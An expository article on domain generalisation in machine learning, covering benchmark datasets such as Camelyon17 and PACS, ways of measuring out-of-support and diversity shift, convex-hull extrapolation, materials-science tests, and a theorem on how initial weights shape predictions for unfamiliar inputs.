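# Domain generalisation as extrapolation beyond the training distribution, and why no method has given consistent gains

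## The task of predicting in an unseen domain

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a model on labelled data from one or more sources so that it predicts well on data from a source it wasn't trained on. The sources might be hospitals, cameras, countries or styles of drawing. Standard methods assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, which is usually false for a new source. Researchers have worked on the problem under various names since about 2011 and have proposed dozens of algorithms, but ordinary training has proved hard to beat.

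*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying changes of this kind, includes a medical example of the difficulty. Pathologists had marked the tumour regions on fifty slides of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients, ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. The slides yielded about 450,000 small square patches, and the model had to decide whether the centre of each patch contained tumour tissue. Half of the centres did, so guessing would score 50%.

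Koh and colleagues trained a neural network on patches from three of the hospitals. It was right on 93.2% of other patches from the same three hospitals, but on only 70.3% of patches from the fifth. The accuracy on the fifth hospital varied by several percentage points between training runs that differed only in their random seed. The drop is probably due to staining, because laboratories dye tissue before they put it under a microscope, and the colours vary from one hospital to the next.

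To check whether accuracy was lower simply because the fifth hospital's slides are harder to read, the researchers moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the same kind of network could classify the slides better once it had some training data from that hospital.

### Domains, risk and ordinary training

A domain is a source or condition of data collection, such as one hospital, one camera or one drawing style. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input (such as a patch of tissue) and $y$ is its label (tumour or no tumour). *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) calls the distribution that developers use to build a model the reference distribution, and the one on which the model is used the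 shifted distribution. In domain generalisation, the reference distribution is all the training domains pooled. The shift may change only how often familiar kinds of input appear, or it may introduce inputs that the training domains could not have produced, such as sketches when the model was trained on photographs.

The usual measure of how well a model predicts is its risk. Let $f$ be the model and $\ell$ a loss function, which puts a number on the error of a single prediction (in the simplest case, 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong). The risk of $f$ in a domain with distribution $P$ is the expected loss over examples from that domain:

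$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Nobody can compute the average loss over the whole distribution exactly, because only a sample from it is available. Ordinary training instead minimises the average loss on the sample, called the empirical risk. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

With several training domains, the simplest course is to pool the data and carry on as before. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, write this pooled ERM in a form that gives every domain the same weight. With $d$ training domains and $n_i$ examples from domain $i$, it picks

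$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\ell\big(f(x_{ij}),\, y_{ij}\big)$$

The inner sum averages the loss within one domain, and the outer sum averages over domains. A common variant takes a single average over all examples, so a hospital with 9,000 patches counts nine times as much as one with 1,000. In both versions, the trained model predicts from $x$ alone, without a domain label.

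### The formal task and its neighbours

Most later work states the task much as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) do in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. The learner receives labelled datasets from domains 1 to $d$, and the examples in dataset $i$ are independent draws from a distribution $P_i$. The goal is a predictor with low risk in domain $d+1$, whose distribution differs from all the others. No inputs or labels from domain $d+1$ are available during training.

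Without further assumptions, the task has no general solution, because domain $d+1$ could be anything. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that a method must therefore assume some invariance, a relation between features and label that is the same in every domain, including the unseen one. Algorithms differ in which invariance they assume and how they estimate it from the training domains.

Several related problems differ mainly in what the learner may use from the test domain. Ordinary supervised learning has no separate test domain, as when a tumour classifier will only read new slides from the three hospitals it was trained on. In domain adaptation, the learner has labelled data from the training domains and unlabelled inputs from the test domain, as if the fifth hospital had sent its slides but no pathologist had marked them. In transfer learning, as the term is usually used, the learner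 also has at least a few labelled examples from the test domain. The experiment with the extra slide is an example, in which one labelled slide raised accuracy by about twelve points.

Terminology varies, and Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, count domain generalisation as a form of transfer learning in which the target domain is missing. They explain that adapting a model to each new domain means repeating the work every time, and that in medical diagnosis there may not be enough time to do so. Domain generalisation also differs from adaptation in its aim, which is to do well in whichever domain comes next rather than in one particular domain that is already available.

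Koh and colleagues also distinguish domain generalisation from subpopulation shift. In a subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in the training data and only the proportions change. The aim is typically to do well even in the domain where the model performs worst. A satellite-image classifier trained mostly on images of the Americas and tested on Africa faces a subpopulation shift if its training set contained any images of Africa.

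### Where the task came from and where it arises

The problem goes back to *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011). Its motivating application was flow cytometry, a technique for measuring the physical and chemical properties of individual cells in a sample such as blood. Before a pathologist can use the measurements to diagnose leukaemia, someone has to separate the lymphocytes from the other cells. In clinical practice this means drawing lines and polygons by hand on a series of scatter plots, and a modern laboratory sees dozens of cases a day. Laboratories keep records of past patients whose cells an expert has sorted. Each of these patients is a labelled domain, and a new patient is an unseen domain.

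Patients differ, for biological reasons and because of variation in the measurement itself. But nearly every cell type of interest has a known tendency to score high or low on most of the measured properties, whoever the patient is. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, an extended treatment of the 2011 work, turn this regularity into an assumption. They suppose that there is a probability distribution $\mu$ over domains, and that the past patients and the new one are all independent draws from it. A good predictor is one whose risk is low on average over new draws:

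$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\,[R_P(f)]$$

This gives the phrase "an unseen domain" a definite meaning and makes the number of training domains a kind of sample size, separate from the number of examples in each. For example, we can learn a lot about a single patient from ten thousand of their cells, but very little about how patients vary.

In the original formulation by Blanchard and colleagues, the predictor takes as input both the cell in question and the whole unlabelled sample from the new patient, which carries information about that patient. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places this approach, known as marginal transfer learning, between adaptation and generalisation proper, because the test domain does eventually supply unlabelled data. Most later methods predict from the single input alone. Zhu and colleagues attribute this change largely to the datasets, as research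 moved from flow cytometry to computer vision. In computer vision, one classifier can in principle serve every domain, because a dog has the same label in a photograph as in a painting.

Developers can rarely collect training data from every place where people will use a model. Ecologists put up new camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion) in places with different light and vegetation. Governments and aid organisations would like to map poverty from satellite images in countries where nobody has paid for field surveys to supply the labels. Self-driving cars encounter weather that was not in their training data. A new domain does not always reduce accuracy much. Koh and colleagues chose their ten datasets because accuracy fell sharply on them, and they left out others, also from real applications, in which the new domain made little difference. The drop at the fifth hospital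 is an example of how far accuracy can fall, and cannot be used to estimate how often such drops occur.

### The datasets that recur

Researchers studying the task repeatedly use the same dozen or so datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz combined the first six in the table with an artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, in a testbed named DomainBed. The last three belong to WILDS.

| Dataset | Inputs and labels | Domains | Examples |
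|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | Six angles of rotation, from 0° to 75° | 70,000 |
| PACS | Images of animals and objects, 7 classes | Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 9,991 |
| VLCS | Photographs, 5 classes | Four older photo collections | 10,729 |
| Office-Home | Images of everyday objects, 65 classes | Art, clip art, product pictures, real-world photographs | 15,588 |
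| Terra Incognita | Photographs of wild animals, 10 classes | Four camera-trap locations | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | Images of objects, 345 classes | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 586,575 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue patches, tumour or no tumour | Five hospitals | 455,954 |
| iWildCam | Camera-trap photographs, 182 classes | 323 camera traps | 203,029 |
| FMoW | Satellite images, 62 types of building or land use | Year and region of the world | 523,846 |

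"Domain" means different things across the datasets in this table. In PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet it mostly means a style of picture. VLCS contains only photographs, and its domains differ in who collected them and how. In Terra Incognita and iWildCam each domain is a camera fixed in one spot, so the background, the lighting and the usual animals change together between domains. FMoW's training images date from before 2013 and its test images from 2016 or later, so the test years are new, but the regions also appear in training. Its score is the accuracy in the worst-performing region.

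The style datasets are convenient but somewhat artificial. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge this about the benchmarks they use, noting that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would label a few cartoons. Hospital and camera-trap datasets are closer to situations in which a developer cannot label examples from the new domain.

Researchers usually use ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, as a single training domain and then test on one of several companion sets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use three of these. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs that closely resemble the originals, ImageNet Sketch contains sketches of the same classes, and ImageNet-R contains "renditions" of some of those classes, such as paintings, sculptures and cartoons. Researchers also use ImageNet for pretraining, so many of the networks they test on PACS or DomainNet have already trained on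 it.

### Holding out one domain at a time

A truly unseen domain is of no use for measuring accuracy, because nobody has labels for it. Researchers therefore take a dataset with several labelled domains, hide one of them, train on the rest and test on the hidden one. They then repeat the procedure until every domain has had its turn, and average the results. For PACS this means four rounds of training: one model learns from art, cartoons and photographs and faces the sketches, another learns from everything except the cartoons, and so on. This is leave-one-domain-out testing. (The same device has another use within the training domains, where it can help to choose a model's settings.)

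In 2013, Muandet and colleagues used cell data from thirty transplant patients, holding out each patient once as the unseen domain. A standard classifier trained on pooled cells averaged 92.0% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. With that much variation, a result from one held-out patient is very weak evidence of how well a method generalises.

Average accuracy can also obscure large differences between domains. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran ERM on DomainNet, accuracy averaged 41.2% over the six hidden domains, but it was 60.6% when photographs were hidden and 12.8% when quick drawings were. A method could raise the average by a point by improving slightly on every domain, or by improving a lot on clip art and not at all on quick drawings, where improvement is most needed.

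WILDS uses fixed splits instead. In Camelyon17, three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies data for choosing settings, and a fifth supplies the test data. This takes less computation and makes everybody's results comparable, but the results depend heavily on which hospital is used for the test. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth because its patches looked the most distinctive. The same networks reached 84.9% at the fourth hospital, though that figure is slightly inflated because the researchers used that hospital's data to decide when to stop training.

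Both practices estimate the average risk over new domains from the few available. The estimate's reliability depends on how those domains were chosen. The iWildCam splits assign cameras at random, with 48 in the test set, so the score is a reasonable guide to how a model would do on another camera of the same sort. The four styles in PACS were not sampled at random, so an average over them is a much weaker guide to how a model would do on a fifth.

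## Inputs outside the training distribution and how they are measured

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce with non-negligible probability. If a model trains only on daylight photographs, a photograph taken at night is outside the support of its training data, and the model has to extrapolate to classify it.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues divide distribution shifts into two types. A shift is in-support if every input from the shifted distribution could reasonably have come from the reference distribution, and out-of-support if at least one could not. They illustrate both with a classifier that tells cats from dogs. Suppose that 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and that this link reverses at test time. The shift is in-support because the training data included some outdoor cats and indoor dogs. A model that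 relies on the background will still make many mistakes, because the link between background and animal was a spurious correlation (one that holds in the training data and fails elsewhere). If instead all the training photographs were taken in daytime and the test photographs at night, the shift is out-of-support, and the model may fail because it has never trained on such lighting.

The word "reasonably" is needed because camera sensors add random noise, so almost any pattern of pixels has a tiny chance of coming from any domain. Someone has to decide what counts as negligible, and the boundary is gradual. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built artificial shifts that show this. They tinted ImageNet photographs by mixing a colour into every pixel, always choosing the colour at random for the test set. The shift was out-of-support if the training photographs had no tint, and in-support if half of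 them had a colour specific to their class and the other half a random one. When they raised the class-specific share to 90%, they described the result as "close" to an out-of-support shift, because random tints had become rare in training.

### Which shifts contain new inputs

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge that domain generalisation problems are "nearly always out-of-support". They give no count of datasets for this, but the condition is easy to meet, since a single unfamiliar input is enough. For example, a new camera trap would qualify if most of its photographs resembled the old ones but a few had snow on the lens. The label therefore doesn't indicate how many of the test inputs are new.

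Several other kinds of shift are typically in-support. In a label shift, the classes become more or less common but the inputs within each class keep the same distribution, as when a clinic starts to see more patients with tumours. Subpopulation shifts are usually in-support too, but some researchers also use that name when a group is missing from the training data, which makes the shift out-of-support. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, call the case in which some value of an attribute never occurs in training "unseen data shift".

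Most natural shifts mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Some sketches, for example, are nearly photographic, while others are a few lines on a white page. Asking how much of a test set is unfamiliar is therefore more useful than giving the whole set one label.

### Splitting a test set with a classifier

Ideally, one would sort the images in a test set by estimating each image $x$'s probability density under the reference distribution, $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$, and marking images with very low values as out-of-support. Such densities are hard to estimate for inputs with as many dimensions as images have, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead estimate the ratio $p_{\text{ref}}(x)/p_{\text{shift}}(x)$, which is how much more likely the image is under the reference distribution than under the shifted one.

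They pool 100,000 ImageNet photographs with the images of the shifted dataset and train a classifier to predict which of the two sources an image came from. Bayes' rule then turns the classifier's output into the ratio:

$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{shift}}(x)} = \frac{P(\text{ref}\mid x)}{P(\text{shift}\mid x)}\cdot\frac{P(\text{shift})}{P(\text{ref})}$$

The last factor corrects for the sizes of the two sources in the pool. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images and ImageNet photographs outnumber them ten to one, so its factor is 0.1. If the classifier gives an image an even chance of having come from either source, the ratio is $1 \times 0.1 = 0.1$. Because the pool contains so many more ImageNet photographs, an even chance is strong evidence that the image is unusual for ImageNet.

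Images with a ratio below 0.2 go into the out-of-support split and the rest into the in-support split. The classifier is a large network pretrained on two billion captioned images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues train it ten times, each time leaving out a different tenth of the shifted dataset, so that it never scores an image it has trained on. They also rescale its outputs into probabilities, so that about 70% of the images given a 70% chance of being from the shifted dataset are from it.

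| Dataset | In-support images | Out-of-support images | Share in-support |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | 19.2% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | 0.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | 2.0% |

The splits look sensible for the sketches and renditions, where the few in-support images are visibly more realistic than the rest. The result for ImageNet-V2 is stranger, because the dataset was meant to reproduce ImageNet and the method still puts four fifths of it out of support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the images in its two splits are hard to tell apart by eye.

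One problem is that an input can have a low ratio without being rare in the training data. The method marks an input as out-of-support if it is at least five times rarer in the training data than in the test data. If dusk photographs make up 10% of the training data and 60% of the test data, their ratio is about 0.17, so the method would mark them all as out-of-support.

The classifier may also separate datasets by irrelevant differences. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) trained a neural network to tell which of three large and varied collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp) an image came from. The network was right 84.7% of the time on images it had not trained on, where guessing would score 33%. This work repeated a 2011 experiment by Torralba and Efros, who could already tell datasets apart with simple classifiers and hand-designed image features. According to *What Are We Really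 Measuring?* (2026), researchers now use the same test to measure bias in datasets as different as number plates and brain scans.

So if a classifier can tell two datasets apart, that is only weak evidence that either contains anything substantially new. If someone saved half of a photo collection at lower quality, a good classifier could probably separate the halves, and the lower-quality copies would get very low ratios. But superficial differences can still reduce a model's accuracy. The colour of a tissue stain is irrelevant to whether a patch contains tumour, yet it is the likely reason accuracy fell so far at the fifth hospital in Camelyon17. We can only find out whether a difference matters by testing the model itself.

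### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Splitting inputs into familiar and unfamiliar doesn't measure how much the links between features and labels have changed. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) measures both how unfamiliar the inputs are and how much these links have changed. It assumes that some features of an input determine its label in the same way everywhere, while others do not. Both measures concern the features that do not determine the label, such as an aeroplane's colour or whether it is flying.

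Let $p(z)$ be the probability density of such a feature $z$ in the training data and $q(z)$ its density in the test data. Ye and colleagues divide the possible values of $z$ into two sets. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the values that occur in only one of the datasets, so that $p(z)\,q(z) = 0$, and the set $\mathcal{T}$ contains the values that occur in both. Diversity shift is defined over $\mathcal{S}$ and correlation shift over $\mathcal{T}$:

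$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Within $\mathcal{S}$ one of the two densities is zero, so diversity shift is the average of the share of training examples with features missing from the test data and the share of test examples with features missing from the training data. Correlation shift adds up how much the label probabilities change for each shared feature. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either dataset. Both measures lie between 0 and 1.

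This example uses the cats and dogs again, with the time of day as the only feature $z$. For each time of day, the table gives the share of photographs taken then and the share of those photographs that show cats. Overall, half the animals in each dataset are cats.

| Time of day | Share of training data | Share of test data | Cats, training | Cats, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80% | 0% | 40% | – |
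| Dusk | 20% | 20% | 90% | 10% |
| Night | 0% | 80% | – | 60% |

Day and night each occur in only one dataset, so they make up $\mathcal{S}$:

$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8$$

Dusk is the only shared value. Its weight is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.2} = 0.2$. The probability of "cat" at dusk falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the probability of "dog" rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so the sum over labels is 1.6:

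$$D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.2\times 1.6 = 0.16$$

The link between dusk and cats has almost completely reversed, but the correlation shift is small because only a fifth of the photographs show dusk. In general, diversity shift and correlation shift can't add up to more than 1, because the more of the data has features found in only one dataset, the less has features found in both. If the diversity shift is 0.8, the correlation shift can be at most 0.2.

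A change in frequencies alone doesn't affect either measure. Both would be zero if the test data contained the same times of day as the training data in different proportions, with the same share of cats at each. Diversity shift is also symmetric between the training and test data, whereas extrapolation is not. If the training photographs were half day and half night and the test photographs were all night, the diversity shift would be 0.25, even though the test data would contain nothing new to the model.

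### Estimating the two shifts

The relevant features of real images and their densities are unknown, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training examples from test examples, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do. Ye and colleagues' network also receives each example's label, so it can detect a change in how a feature relates to the label even when the feature is equally common in both datasets. They sample the classes equally often so that the network can't tell the datasets apart by class frequencies alone.

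The network reduces each image to eight numbers, the features $z$. Ye and colleagues estimate $p$ and $q$ by kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump at each data point and adds the bumps up. They then draw 10,000 points from the combined distribution of features and approximate the two integrals by a weighted average over those points. A point counts towards diversity shift if its estimated density in either dataset is below $10^{-12}$, towards correlation shift if its density in both is above $5\times10^{-4}$, and otherwise towards neither.

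The eight numbers may also carry information about features that do determine the label. Ye and colleagues argue that these features should add almost nothing to either integral, because they assume the features occur in both datasets and have the same link to the label. That assumption would fail if a new domain contained breeds of dog that looked unlike any in training, and the method would then count the breeds as diversity shift.

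To check their estimator, Ye and colleagues manipulated Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green whose colour is linked to the label. They set the strength of the link to 0.1 in the training data and varied it from 0.1 to 0.9 in the test data. The estimated correlation shift rose from 0.00 to 0.67, while diversity shift stayed at zero. When they set the link back to 0.1 and added blue to the test digits, diversity shift rose to 0.93 and correlation shift returned to zero. The estimator therefore separates the two kinds of shift well on artificial data.

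### Where the datasets fall

The next table gives Ye and colleagues' estimates for the usual benchmarks, with error bars from five runs. The estimates for the ImageNet variants compare them with ImageNet itself.

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Office-Home | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
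| Camelyon17 | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| CelebA | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
| NICO | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.01 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |

The standard domain generalisation datasets have mostly diversity shift, which fits the view that they require extrapolation. In the datasets with mostly correlation shift, the shift comes from how researchers arranged the data. CelebA uses photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. One of its two training environments has 11,671 blond women and 462 blond men, while the test set has 362 of each. In NICO, the task is to tell whether a picture shows an animal or a vehicle. One training environment has 400 vehicles and 10 animals on snow, while the test set has 10 vehicles and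 90 animals on snow. Men, women and snow all appear in both the training and test data, so very little in the test data is new. Ye and colleagues used both groups of datasets to compare algorithms and found none that consistently beat ERM on both.

Some of these estimates are unreliable. The Camelyon17 estimate exceeds the theoretical maximum of 1, and its error bar covers most of the possible range. On PACS, single estimates with the standard network ranged from 0.56 to 0.97, and a different network once produced 2.68. The estimates can be used to divide the datasets roughly into two groups, but not to rank them within either group. Ye and colleagues point out that the estimates also don't measure difficulty. Office-Home has a low diversity shift, but ERM with a small network classified only 63% of its images correctly.

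The two methods disagree about the ImageNet variants. The density ratio classes 98% of ImageNet-R and 81% of ImageNet-V2 as out-of-support, yet their diversity shifts are only 0.06 and 0.01. The thresholds probably explain much of this. The first method counts an image as out-of-support if it is ten times rarer in ImageNet than in the other dataset, whereas the second counts a feature as new only if its estimated density is practically zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used a much larger network as their classifier, which could pick up subtler differences. Ye and colleagues interpret the large correlation shift of ImageNet-V2 as a real change in how features relate to labels, but the dataset has only ten images per class, too few to estimate a separate density for each class reliably.

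### The convex hull of the training data

An older, mathematical definition of extrapolation needs no classifier or threshold. It uses the convex hull of a set of points, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. On a line, the hull is the stretch from the smallest point to the largest, and on a plane it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. Predicting inside the hull is interpolation, and predicting outside it is extrapolation.

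This definition stops being useful for images, as Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun showed in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021). They start from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier points tends to 1 if $N$ is greater than $2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 if it is smaller. For 100 dimensions the threshold is about eleven trillion points. CIFAR, the usual training set of small colour photographs, has 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image has 3,072 dimensions.

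High-dimensional shapes have nearly all their volume close to the surface. In a ball of 100 dimensions, more than 99% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius. A typical new point is therefore near the edge, where it can easily be more extreme than the earlier points in some direction. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) concluded that generalisation with high-dimensional data requires extrapolation even when training and test data come from the same distribution.

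New images can fall outside the convex hull of the training images even though images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. Balestriero and colleagues tested artificial data lying on a single curve that bends through many dimensions, and found that restricting the data to a curve did not make new points more likely to fall inside the hull. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space containing the data, which can be large even for a single curve.

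Replacing pixels with the features that a network has learned does not help much either. Balestriero and colleagues used an ImageNet-pretrained network that represents each image with 512 numbers, and kept a few of those numbers at random. With ten numbers, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of a million training images, but only 26% did with twenty and 1% with thirty.

These were ordinary test images from the same source as the training images, and networks classify them well. Checking whether a slide lies inside the hull therefore can't show whether it came from a familiar hospital or an unfamiliar one, because new slides from either will almost certainly lie outside. The hull can also contain inputs unlike anything in the training data. For example, if all the training photographs were taken at noon or midnight, a picture of intermediate brightness may lie inside it.

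An input's distance from the hull may still be informative. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds, like Balestriero and colleagues, that all test images fall outside the hull of the training set, and that image classification requires significant extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space. But it describes the extent of the extrapolation as limited. A test that only checks whether an input is inside or outside the hull does not distinguish a photograph slightly outside it from a sketch far outside it.

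The geometry applies to domains as well as to single inputs. In Rotated MNIST the domains differ only in angle, so digits rotated by 30° lie between the training domains at 15° and 45°, while digits rotated by 75° lie beyond all the training domains. Hospitals differ in stain, scanner, patients and much else. If a model is trained on data from only three hospitals, a fourth is very likely to fall outside their range in at least one respect.

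### New by name and new to the model

Whether an input lies within the support of the training distribution depends on the representation, which is the set of features used to compare inputs. Almost all photographs are new as arrays of pixels, but a cat at night may have the same outline as a cat by day. A claim that an input lies outside the training distribution is therefore incomplete unless the representation is specified.

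Chemistry and materials science offer the clearest evidence, because researchers can leave something definite, such as a chemical element, out of the training data. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) did this in more than 700 tasks in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. The models predicted a material's formation energy, the change in energy when it forms from its elements. In each task, the researchers tested the models on one group of materials, such as all those that contain magnesium or all those with a certain crystal symmetry, and trained them on the rest.

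Most of these tasks were easy. Li and colleagues scored the predictions by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. They left out one element at a time from a large database, so the training data contained no compounds of that element. A neural network designed for crystals still scored above 0.95 on 85% of the elements, and much simpler models built from decision trees did so on 68%.

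Much of the models' success came from how they represented elements. They described each element by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so an element missing from the training data usually fell among elements that were in it. If each element has only an arbitrary code, a model has no basis for relating a new element to the rest. A language model that took elements as text symbols predicted well on familiar chemistry but did worst of all the models on most of the missing elements.

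Li and colleagues then checked where the test materials lay in the models' own representations. They projected these representations onto a plane with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together, and estimated how densely the training data covered each test point. In one database, 76% of the magnesium compounds lay in well-covered regions, while 87% of the oxygen compounds lay outside them. The network's $R^2$ was close to 0 on these oxygen compounds and above 0.9 on the others. Li and colleagues also found that 92% of the materials with five or more elements were within the training coverage, although other researchers had presented predictions for such materials, after training on simpler ones, as an emergent ability of large models.

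The distinction also predicted the effect of more data. Errors on the materials with five or more elements fell steadily as the training set grew. Errors on hydrogen compounds, most of which lay outside the coverage, rose fivefold as the training set grew from ten thousand to a million hydrogen-free structures. The 2025 journal version concludes that most such tests "reflect interpolation, not true extrapolation".

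The method can hide extrapolation because it reduces the data to fewer dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight techniques for reducing dimensions to the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of all the others. In the two-dimensional pictures, many corners appeared to lie among the others. UMAP was not one of the eight, but it too preserves local neighbourhoods better than overall shape. Li and colleagues also found many individual exceptions to the link between coverage and error. The best support for their division is that errors were, on average, much larger outside the covered region than inside it.

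A molecule may look completely new by one measure and ordinary by another. Chemists often describe a molecule by a fingerprint, which lists the known fragments it contains. *Benchmarking machine learning and molecular dynamics methods* notes that a fragment absent from the training data activates no informative part of the fingerprint, so new compounds score near-zero similarity to everything. If distance is based on continuous properties such as size and polarity instead, a few properties with a large spread can dominate it.

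To help predict failure, a measure of novelty has to be computed without the test labels and then compared with the errors. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), a review of machine learning in quantum chemistry, instead counts a prediction as interpolation if it is accurate, which can be judged only afterwards. Classifying inputs by the atoms they contain could mislead here, because the models take electron density as input, which does not identify the atoms. They may therefore work on a wider range of substances than a list of training atoms would suggest. But if accuracy defines interpolation, models do badly at extrapolation by definition.

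Support concerns only the inputs, but a task can also require extrapolation in the outputs. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) tests the two separately. One test set contains materials from structural groups absent from training, with property values inside the training range. Another contains materials from groups seen in training, with property values beyond that range, as in a search for a material better than any known one. Image classification rarely requires extrapolation in the outputs, because the set of classes is normally the same in every domain.

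## What training data can settle about inputs of a new kind

Suppose a neural network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which the top-left pixel is always red. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that two rules fit this data perfectly. One is to answer "cat" whenever the photograph shows a cat. The other, "cat XOR pixel colour", gives the opposite answers when the pixel is yellow but the same answers when it is red, so more photographs with a red pixel can't separate the two rules.

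Nobody expects a real network to start confusing cats with dogs because of one yellow pixel. The training data fit both rules equally well, so the reason for that confidence must lie in the learning procedure, which somehow favours the rule that ignores the pixel.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same puzzle in 1946 with the invented word "grue". In Aaronson and colleagues' version, it means green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every green emerald seen so far is as much evidence that emeralds are grue as that they are green. Goodman argued that we can't choose "green" for being simpler, because which idea is simpler depends on the vocabulary. If a language had basic words only for "grue" and "bleen" (blue until that date and green thereafter), its speakers would have to describe green as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter". Similarly, a network whose parameters made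 the XOR rule easier to express might well learn that rule from the same photographs.

### How the starting weights can decide the answer

Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a theorem about a model simple enough to calculate exactly what the data settle. The model is logistic regression. It has a vector of weights $w$, gives an input $x$ the score $w^\top x$, and predicts the label $y = 1$ if the score is positive and $y = -1$ if it is negative. Training minimises the logistic loss over the training set $S$:

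$$L(w) = \sum_{(x,y)\in S}\log\big(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x}\big)$$

The theorem makes two assumptions. The training inputs lie in a subspace $W$ with fewer dimensions than the whole input space (for example, because one feature is always zero), and the loss has a minimum. Gradient descent with a suitable learning rate, starting from weights $w_{\text{init}}$, then converges to

$$\hat{w} = w^* + \text{proj}_{W^\perp} w_{\text{init}}$$

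Here $w^*$ lies in $W$ and depends only on the training data. The second term is the part of the initial weights at right angles to $W$. The proof rests on the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla L(w) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\frac{y}{1+e^{y\,w^\top x}}\,x$$

Each term of the gradient is a training input multiplied by a number, so the gradient always lies in $W$, and gradient descent never changes the part of the weights at right angles to $W$. That part doesn't affect the loss, because it contributes nothing to the score of any training input. Within $W$ the loss is strictly convex and has a single lowest point, which gradient descent reaches from any starting weights.

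A two-dimensional example shows the consequence. Suppose the only training inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. The first has the label $+$ in three cases out of four, and the second has the label $-$ in three cases out of four. The average loss is then

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\log(1+e^{-w_1}) + \tfrac{1}{4}\log(1+e^{w_1})$$

The loss is lowest when the model gives the more common label a probability of 3/4, which happens at $w_1 = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The second weight does not appear in the loss. The table compares two models that start with different second weights and are then given the new input $(1,2)$, whose score is $w_1 + 2w_2$.

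| Initial second weight | Final weights | Average training loss | Score at (1, 2) | Probability of + |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1.10, −1) | 0.56 | −0.90 | 29% |
| 0.5 | (1.10, 0.5) | 0.56 | 2.10 | 89% |

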